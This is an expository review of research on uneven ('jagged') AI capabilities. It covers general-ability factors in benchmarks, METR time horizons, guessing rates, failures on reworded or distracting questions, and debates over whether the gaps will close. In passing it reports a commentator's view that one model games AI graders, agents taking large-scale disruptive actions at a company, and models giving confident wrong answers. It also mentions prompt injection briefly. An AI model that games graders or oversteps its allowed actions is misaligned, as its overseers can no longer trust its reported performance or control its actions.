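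Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't capture everything about a model but does quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on that number explained an average of 81% of the variance. The errors often followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

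Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a general ability behind benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. A model's score on this second component rose with its results on tests in which it acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and fell with its results on tests of video and the hardest mathematics. The author couldn't quite name the component until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

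The first component's share is lower here than in the other studies, possibly because Epoch used only benchmarks created since 2023, so the models probably had a narrower range of ability. The estimate is rough because many scores were missing and Epoch filled them in using the five most similar models, which probably made the table more orderly than the real scores.

### Perfect correlation with a growing gap

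A strong general factor is entirely compatible with jaggedness. Suppose five models have the following z-scores against a human baseline, with each model's jaggedness index J in the last column:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the variance. But J doubles from the first model to the last. The best model performs far better than people in mathematics but still worse than them in visual reasoning.

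To see why, write the z-score of model m on test i as

z_mi = a_i + b_i·g_m + e_mi,

where g_m is the model's general ability, measured from the average model. The constant a_i is how far the average model is above or below people on the test, b_i is how fast scores rise with general ability, and e_mi is whatever is peculiar to this model on this test. In the table, a is 1 for mathematics and −2 for visual reasoning, b is 1 and 0.5, and every e is 0. Step 2 of the factor analysis subtracts each test's average, which removes a_i completely. It also divides by the standard deviation, which hides the fact that mathematics improves twice as fast. Both of these are part of what makes the models jagged.

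Conversely, if every model scored within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human mean on every test, and the differences between models were random, there would be no general factor, and no model's J could be above 0.1.

A strong general factor implies that e_mi is small, so models have similar strengths and weaknesses. This fits the visual exam by Zhang and colleagues, in which all six models scored zero at following a curve and listing the other curves it crossed. Someone who finds a serious weakness in one leading model therefore has some reason to expect it in other leading models, and switching to a competitor may not help.

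People wouldn't fit on the index's scale. As long as the slopes are positive, a higher C means a higher predicted score on every test. But in the comparison by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the human average on a mathematics contest and well below it on visual puzzles. No single value of C for the average person could produce both results, even allowing for the differences between the two human groups.

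### The same pattern in METR's time horizons

METR's measurements of real models show a similar pattern. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Yet METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth across domains. Skills that grow exponentially at the same rate will correlate almost perfectly across models, even if the models are much better at one skill than another.

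*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results and finds that the horizon doubles about every six months. If visual computer use improved at that rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap would put it about three years behind software.

Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. Some of this variation may come from errors in the human times, and experts would also find some of these tasks harder than others.

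Researchers disagree about how closely difficulty for AI follows human time. *BRIDGE* finds a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without requiring a straight line, and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His curve also predicted held-out data better. The two findings needn't conflict, because a straight line can fit fairly well over a wide range and still miss a flat stretch.

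Long tasks are also hard to measure. METR warns on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their update for METR includes checks on the time horizons and a modelling method called MCI. With any method, a single scale fitted to models' results can measure jaggedness only if there is separate human data for each kind of task.

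### Why scores rise together

Part of the correlation comes from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. If release date accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each of two skills, their correlation across all the models will be 0.75 even if the skills are unrelated among models released at the same time. This helps explain why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath correlate strongly overall even though current models differ on them.

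*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such data in the deep world.

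The training experiments on small models suggest that abilities are partly shared. When Yang and colleagues trained models on one subject, scores improved in every other subject tested, but scores on puzzles and logic improved a lot only with direct training. Such weak transfer is unlikely to produce correlations of 0.7 by itself, although pretraining may spread improvements much more widely than reinforcement learning does.

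Epoch AI suggests settling the question with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models can't have seen in training. If scores on it followed general ability, that would favour the "deep" world, in which one general ability explains benchmark scores. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### How the choice of benchmarks affects the result

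Benchmarks are not a random sample of the tasks people might want a model to do. Epoch AI tries to collect ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible, but AI developers also concentrate on valuable skills and watch the widely used tests, so Epoch's index probably overrepresents what they train for. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so tasks that look ten years away are probably missing.

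The choice of tests can produce a large general factor almost by itself. If eight out of ten tests measured the same skill, and the other two were unrelated to it and to each other, the first component would capture 80% of the variance, more than in any of the studies above. Test choice can't fully explain the result from the study of 156 models, where even the lowest loading was high. But a skill that none of the ten tests covers can't lower the share of variance captured, however badly models do at it.

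Benchmarks also over-represent tasks that a program can mark. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The Epoch index, a general score, may therefore predict results on other benchmarks well but performance at work poorly. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. But when Naam used the Epoch index to estimate how long a task models could complete 80% of the time, his estimate was 41 times the figure he derived from Google's internal data.

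Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overestimates their models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes its own Intelligence Index, responded in September by giving more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the best models had nearly solved it. Such changes affect scores, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 61 points at the start of September to about 57 in November, after the company moved to a new version of its index.

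Selection can also make models look worse than they would on a random sample of tasks. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, as the car-wash question did. This effect lasts at least until developers start working on those tests.

### What a general score leaves out

A model can improve overall but get worse at something its users care about. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on the company's index for coding agents. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the drop came mainly from a test of answering questions about software, where the new model was more likely to omit key facts.

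The differences are much larger in how often models guess. On a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The company calls this the hallucination rate. The table combines its November figures for OpenAI's models with those for the other three from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*:

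| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 51 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index, yet Claude guesses more than four times as often. The model with the lowest overall score guesses least. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and more reasoning might make a model more likely to answer. But in this small group, guessing rates are much more closely related to the developer than to the overall score, which suggests that they depend heavily on how each company trains its models.

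Guessing rates matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and one guesses on 59% of the rest while the other guesses on 11%. The first will give about 24 wrong answers and the second about 4, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers would rate them as equal. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of declining to answer.

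These figures show that an important part of a model's behaviour can vary almost independently of its general score. They don't show that any of the models is jagged, because Artificial Analysis didn't give the questions to people. Quiz contestants guess too, especially when wrong answers aren't penalised.

Understanding what a user wants may be another such part. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user was asking for, and that most of the feedback he collected was negative. This is one writer's judgement of users' impressions, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but Artificial Analysis had ranked the model second in the world ten days earlier. He also thinks that Astra is very good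 at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would raise its scores on any benchmark that uses such a grader without making it more useful.

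## Whether people can predict which tasks a model will fail

A general score helps someone choose between two models, but it helps little in deciding whether to trust the chosen model with the next task. Most people make that decision using assumptions that work well for human colleagues. Someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind, and someone who answers a question correctly will usually do so again if it is reworded. A model can solve the hard problem and fail the easier one, or answer the original question correctly and get the reworded one wrong.

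### Whether success falls as questions get harder

To test for reversed difficulty, a researcher has to establish how hard each question is for people before looking at the model's answers, because knowing that the model failed a question could lead the researcher to label it easy. The researcher can then sort the questions into bands of increasing difficulty and plot the model's success rate in each. If the rate falls steadily, human difficulty is a useful guide to where the model will fail. But if it falls from 80% in the easiest band to 20% in the hardest, users still have to check the answers in every band, since the model fails one in five of even the easiest questions.

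A few cases where a model fails an easy question but solves a hard one are weak evidence that it differs from people in which questions it tends to fail. Suppose a model solves easy questions 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Given one of each, it will fail the easy one and solve the hard one in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, even though it does worse on hard questions overall, just as people do.

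Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, ran this kind of test on 32 models, the strongest being GPT-4. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and reorganise information, such as turning a medical history into a list of drugs. For most of these tasks, the researchers found a measurable feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum. They converted all the difficulty measures to a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people expected to fail. They gave each model every question in 15 wordings.

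Models succeeded less often as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high almost everywhere. But models rarely got all of the easiest questions right. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and every Llama model got fewer than 60% of the easiest ones right.

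Freedom from errors is a strict standard that people wouldn't meet either. Participants expected about 18% of people to fail at unscrambling "efe". A model that failed 10% of such anagrams would need checking, but it would be no worse than people expect each other to be. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 and its predecessors needed supervision at every level of difficulty than that their order of difficulty differed from people's. If anything, the high correlations suggest that the two orders were roughly the same.

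Supervision didn't work well, though. The older models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, while the newer ones usually gave a plausible wrong one. In a second survey, participants who checked the outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct. They were reliable only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are quick to check.

These results are dated, since none of the models used tools or had been trained to reason at length. In a document accompanying the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from slightly later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These hand-picked examples show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but not how common it was.

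*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes testing directly for tasks that a model performs reliably. It defines a model's reliability frontier as the hardest benchmark in a subject on which the model scores 100%, and uses six mathematics benchmarks that range from single operations to secondary-school problems. These had to be revised versions, because one wrong answer in the key would make a perfect model look unreliable. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a model that errs once in 100 questions has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. Certifying much lower error rates therefore takes thousands of questions.

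### Irrelevant details and changed wording

Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, and subtracting the five small kiwis gives the wrong answer of 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

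The drop alone can't show that models don't really reason, although many people took it as a sign of that. Some pupils would subtract the five kiwis too, because they learn that every number in a school problem usually matters. Researchers would have to test people on both versions to find out how much of the drop is peculiar to models. The extra detail also changes the task, because the solver now has to work out what is relevant. A lower score may therefore mean that the problem got harder, not that the model gives unstable answers to the same problem.

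Distraction also lowers language models' accuracy on problems harder than school arithmetic. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to graduate economics problems cut accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18. The drop was 21.4 points on problems that a model solved at least half the time without the red herring.

Asking the models which problems were hard would not have helped much. When they rated each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, they could identify the very hardest, but their other ratings had little relation to whether they succeeded. The red herring hurt their performance most on the problems they rated as easy.

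Rewording a question without changing its meaning is a cleaner test of instability. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe how a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =". The more heavily trained models in their study were less sensitive to rewording, though it still affected their performance in some cases at every level of difficulty.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) later found a similar pattern in four models, including the small GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini. The models were mostly stable when only the surface of a question changed, and when a question lacked necessary information, they detected this in 92% to 95% of cases. But all four failed on questions with an impossible premise. Stronger models showed the same weakness when they gave directions for fuelling an electric car at a petrol station.

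How well one success predicts success on similar requests varies greatly between models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for reliability across subtly different requests. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 dropped from 96.0% to 88.0%, while the open model Qwen3-32B dropped from 83.1% to 40.0%.

### Rating what each question demands

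*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each question on 18 scales, since a single scale of difficulty can't show whether a question is hard because it needs obscure chemistry or because it needs a long chain of logic. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A written rubric describes each level from 0 (for an ability, the question doesn't need it at all) to 5 or more.

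They had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus about as well as they had agreed with each other. The researchers then measured a model's ability on each scale as follows:

1. For each level l of the scale, keep only the questions whose ratings on all the other scales are no higher than l. This makes it likely that a failure is due to the scale of interest.
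2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

In a preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would pull that average below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the model's success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike scores from factor analysis or the Epoch index.

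The ratings help explain seemingly contradictory results on benchmarks that are all supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where typical questions rate 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where they rate around 4 or 5.

One of the 18 scales covers identifying relevant information, which the kiwi problem requires. OpenAI's o1 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on it than models without reasoning training. This suggests that irrelevant details became less of a problem for reasoning models, but the evidence is indirect because nobody added such details to these questions to test this.

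Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of 15 models to predict its success on new questions. Each forecaster takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the model will succeed. The researchers judged the forecasts by AUROC. For two randomly chosen questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

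The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the forecaster had never seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A Llama model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The probabilities were also accurate, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average.

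This is good evidence that many failures follow a pattern people could learn, but 0.75 still means ranking one pair in four the wrong way round. The pooled figures may also overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one benchmark and 27.2% on another, so a forecaster can do fairly well just by recognising which questions come from a hard benchmark. A user with a series of similar questions needs to know which ones the model will get wrong, which is harder to predict.

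The ratings can't be used to predict when a model will succeed on one wording of a question and fail on another either, because two wordings with the same demands get the same forecast. The car-wash question would probably get low ratings on every scale, and the forecaster would then predict success. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that they tested only text and had few questions at level 5 or above, which matter most for current models.

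### What people expect after one good answer

Most users have neither the ratings nor the forecaster, so they try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make that guess. Paid participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to mathematics, and the survey produced 18,972 such judgements.

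For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. People don't assume that a model which knows physics also knows Japanese literature. To get enough useful data, Vafa and colleagues had to steer the survey towards pairs likely to change people's minds. The changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict them from the text, and it did so better than larger, newer models.

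People's guesses matter because they determine what a model gets used for. If h(x|f) is the share of question x among those that people give to model f, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then the accuracy people actually experience is

Σ_x h(x|f) · t(x).

With a better model, t = 1 for more questions. But a better model can also change h by leading people to use it for questions it can't answer.

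Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind, gains 1 point for each right answer and loses c points for each wrong one. She sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions and gains 100 points. The stronger model impresses her, so she gives it all 300 questions and ends up with 200 − 100c points. If the penalty is small, say c = 0.5, she gains 150 points and the stronger model is the better choice. If c = 3, she loses 100 points, even though the stronger model is at least as good as the weaker one on every question.

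The survey results led to a similar pattern. Larger models fitted people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the trend reversed when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models after short interactions. In those cases, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them.

However, Vafa and colleagues inferred what participants would use a model for rather than observing their choices. They relied on a program trained to predict changes in belief and an assumed rule for turning beliefs into use, so the reversal depends on both. Participants also judged unnamed models after seeing a single answer. People who have used one model for months may judge it better, although the consultants who followed GPT-4's bad advice show that expertise in the task is not enough to judge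 a model well.

### Why better averages can leave the same mistakes

The economist Joshua Gans gives a theoretical account of these mistakes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. It assumes that users know how good an AI is on average but can't see how reliable it is on the task in front of them. The main assumptions are:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders randomly along the line, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks.
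- The AI knows the answers at scattered points. These fall at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between them, the AI makes the best possible estimate.
- A user gains 1 − v/q by relying on the AI for a task, where v is the expected squared error and q is her tolerance for error. Doing without the AI is worth 0. The higher the stakes, the lower q is.
- Her tasks are spread evenly along the line.

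In a gap of length X between two known points, a task at distance d from one end has an expected squared error of

v = d(X − d)/X.

This is 0 at either end of the gap, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are has to rely on the AI for everything or for nothing.

Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long one. Weighted by distance, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate only 6 metres would wrongly judge the bridge safe from the 5-metre average. In the same way, a user's tasks fall disproportionately into the AI's largest gaps because large gaps contain more tasks.

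When points are scattered randomly, the average gap is 1/λ long, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ. The user's average error is therefore 1/(3λ), and she should adopt the AI only if q is at least that large. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap weights short and long gaps equally, and gives an average error of just 1/(6λ). An organisation that trusts this benchmark will adopt the AI too early.

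Improving the AI reduces the error but doesn't remove this discrepancy. The table shows the average value per task for two users, before and after the number of known points doubles:

| Tolerance q | Density λ | Value implied by benchmark | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 0.10 | 1 | −0.67 | −2.33 |
| 0.10 | 2 | +0.17 | −0.67 |

The first user adopts too early and loses, but she stops losing after the improvement. The second user, whose work is more demanding and has higher stakes, rightly stays away at first. After the improvement, she adopts because of the benchmark, and she loses too.

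Benchmarks can also reward the wrong improvements. A new pylon in the middle of either the bridge's short span or its long span cuts the average span to 3.3 metres. But the span under a walker still averages 6.6 metres if the short span is split, compared with 3.6 if the long one is. A developer going by the benchmark has no reason to prefer splitting the long span, though it helps users much more.

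How much of this applies to real AI depends mostly on where benchmarks and users get their tasks. If a benchmark drew tasks at random from actual use, its average would match users' experience. Users' tasks may cluster where the AI is strong, because developers train on the kinds of requests that people send. Many benchmark designers also pick tasks that models can't yet do, which would make scores understate how well the AI does on users' tasks. Gans doesn't estimate the size of the gaps from data, so this model shows how adoption mistakes could survive progress but doesn't show how common they are.

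Users would do much better if they could see the AI's error on each task. When using the AI for every task would just break even, a user who could see these errors would use it for about 60% of her tasks and gain about a third of what perfect answers to all of them would be worth. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the losses it prevents outweigh the effort, and it is most useful when an AI is almost good enough to use without checking.

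In practice, users have to learn where an AI is reliable by trying it. Gans assumes that they estimate the error at each task from their experience with similar ones, and rely on the AI only if

estimated error + safety margin ≤ q,

where the margin is larger for less familiar tasks. People can learn this map quickly for a narrow routine, such as filling in one kind of form, but slowly for open-ended work, where few past tasks resemble the next one.

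This caution creates what Gans calls an abstention trap. A user who only tries tasks she considers safe gets no evidence about the others. A new version of the AI may be excellent at a task its predecessor did badly, but she won't find out unless she tries that task or a very similar one. She can therefore trust an AI too much on one kind of work and too little on another.

A new version of a model can be worse than the old one at some tasks, although the argument about the trap assumes that this never happens and that old habits therefore remain safe. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than its predecessor overall but lower on coding-agent tasks, so people who change models need to retest the tasks they already trust as well as the ones they had given up on.

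## Whether the unevenness will last

People will have to keep retesting new models as long as the models' skills stay uneven. Predictions of how long that will last may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model is 1 standard deviation above the human mean in mathematics and 2 below it in event planning, and each year it improves by 1 standard deviation in mathematics and 0.5 in event planning. After four years it plans events as well as the average person, but the gap between the two skills has grown from 3 standard deviations to 5. A prediction that AI would catch up with people at both tasks and a prediction that it would become more jagged would both be right.

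Tomas Pueyo drew the first of these outcomes in a picture that spread widely on X, showing AI's abilities still jagged but growing past people's in every area. Mollick discusses the picture in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing. He doubts that AI will overtake people everywhere soon, because some weaknesses, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be much harder to fix than others. He and Pueyo largely agree that AI will stay uneven, but disagree about how its weakest skills will compare with people's.

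### Toner's reasons to expect lasting gaps

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that AI may keep getting better and still be bad at important things. Many people at the conference where she spoke expected very powerful AI soon. One reason she gives for lasting unevenness is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the results. Her other reasons have more to do with where the work takes place.

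A model can read a whole codebase as text, but a lot of office work depends on things nobody has written down. One of Toner's colleagues manages the centre's finances through several clumsy university portals. Some of the guidance is out of date, so she has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. Toner thinks a system that could do this at Georgetown would probably have to be rebuilt for another university.

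Some settings are also hostile, unlike a research group, where nobody is trying to make the AI fail. A company that puts an agent on the open web has to expect customers and hackers to try. One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Military users face an enemy with a strong motive to attack their systems.

Physical work is another cause of unevenness, and it affects jobs that look purely mental. Robots can already mix compounds and measure their properties for some kinds of materials research. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, works out why they don't quite fit the purpose and tries again. An AI could in theory advise him over video, but it would lack the decades of tinkering that make a senior colleague's advice useful. The need to manage relationships is a similar cause. For an AI, chatting with one person by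 text is much easier than running a video call with a roomful of people who want different things, or earning a supplier's trust over years.

Some of these gaps come from a lack of context rather than a lack of skill. A brilliant new employee would also struggle with Georgetown's portals in her first week, but unlike a released model, she would remember what she learned. Much of the context problem is therefore a memory problem, and it would shrink if developers gave models a good way to learn on the job. Weaknesses in hostile settings may be harder to fix, because attackers can adapt to each new defence.

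Toner relies on examples rather than measurements, and she calls her conclusions tentative. She also accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then. Her main claim is that the order in which AI gains skills and the delays between them matter.

### Whether models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has suggested a deeper cause. He said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a remark Melanie Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review. He meant that they are worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, and he called this "a very fundamental thing". If he is right, training a model on one skill improves related skills less than it would in a person, and developers have to train many of those skills separately.

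The experiments on small models fit this claim, since practice in one subject usually improved that subject more than the others. But they can't show that models are worse than people at carrying learning from one subject to another, because nobody gave people 5,000 mathematics problems and measured how much their science improved.

Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the failures arguably follow from how language models learn. People have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care what happens to them, while a language model learns by predicting text. In her view, any picture of the world a model has is therefore unlike ours, which is why its mistakes seem bizarre.

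This explains the strangeness of the failures better than it explains why so many of them disappear. For example, models learned to count the r's in "strawberry" without having bodies. Passive prediction also describes pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. It is easier to defend a weaker version of her argument, in which developers can fix any particular failure but new ones will keep turning up in situations far from the training data.

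Mitchell's point about jobs doesn't depend on any of this. A job is more than a list of fixed tasks, because someone has to see how the tasks affect each other and adapt when circumstances change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell writes that AI has not replaced any radiologists and that there is now a dire shortage. This is better evidence that jobs will last than that AI's weaknesses will. Mollick notes that some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's ability. However quickly AI finds promising drugs, for example, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

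### The case for convergence

Toner's clearest example of the opposing view is a chart from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chart shows the growth in computing power behind AI models and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The line continues upwards to an automated AI researcher.

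A single line can't represent an uneven profile. GPT-4 Turbo's IQ results ranged from far above the human average to far below it, so no stage of schooling describes them. But the argument depends only on every skill continuing to improve. METR found similar exponential growth across domains, even though models were far more capable in some than in others. If that continues, a skill three years behind another will reach the same level three years later.

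Another version is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote worker can, so that a company could use it without reorganising. Nobody seems to have built one yet. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on Meta's abandoned plan to become "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60%. The report described agents taking large-scale, disruptive actions. This is a brief second-hand account of one company, so it is weak evidence of what agents will be like in two years.

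Dominic Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives a reason to expect AI to catch up with people even in taste and judgement. People are good at recognising faces, using language and guessing what others think because evolution favoured those skills, yet AI has steadily matched or surpassed people at them. Scientific judgement plausibly has the same origin, so he sees no reason for it to be an exception. It might not even be the last skill AI matches. He imagines an AI that could repeat Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but would still be worse than the best salesperson at selling business software.

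Coey, however, doesn't think convergence has begun. He writes that the gap is growing because the best performance keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level. But the two-test example that accompanied Google DeepMind's jaggedness index showed unevenness decreasing, since J fell between two versions of Gemini.

### What automated research would do to the gaps

The most ambitious argument for convergence is that AI will soon do AI research, and can then work on whatever it is still bad at. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

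An outside assessment supports the claim that AI is already speeding up this research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

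Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors, less than a year away.

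Faster research wouldn't necessarily make models less uneven. In the example of mathematics and event planning, doubling both rates of improvement would bring event planning up to the human average in two years instead of four, but the gap would still be 5 standard deviations at that point. If research doubled only the rate for mathematics, the gap after four years would be 9 standard deviations. METR's evidence is compatible with either case because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where models are already strong.

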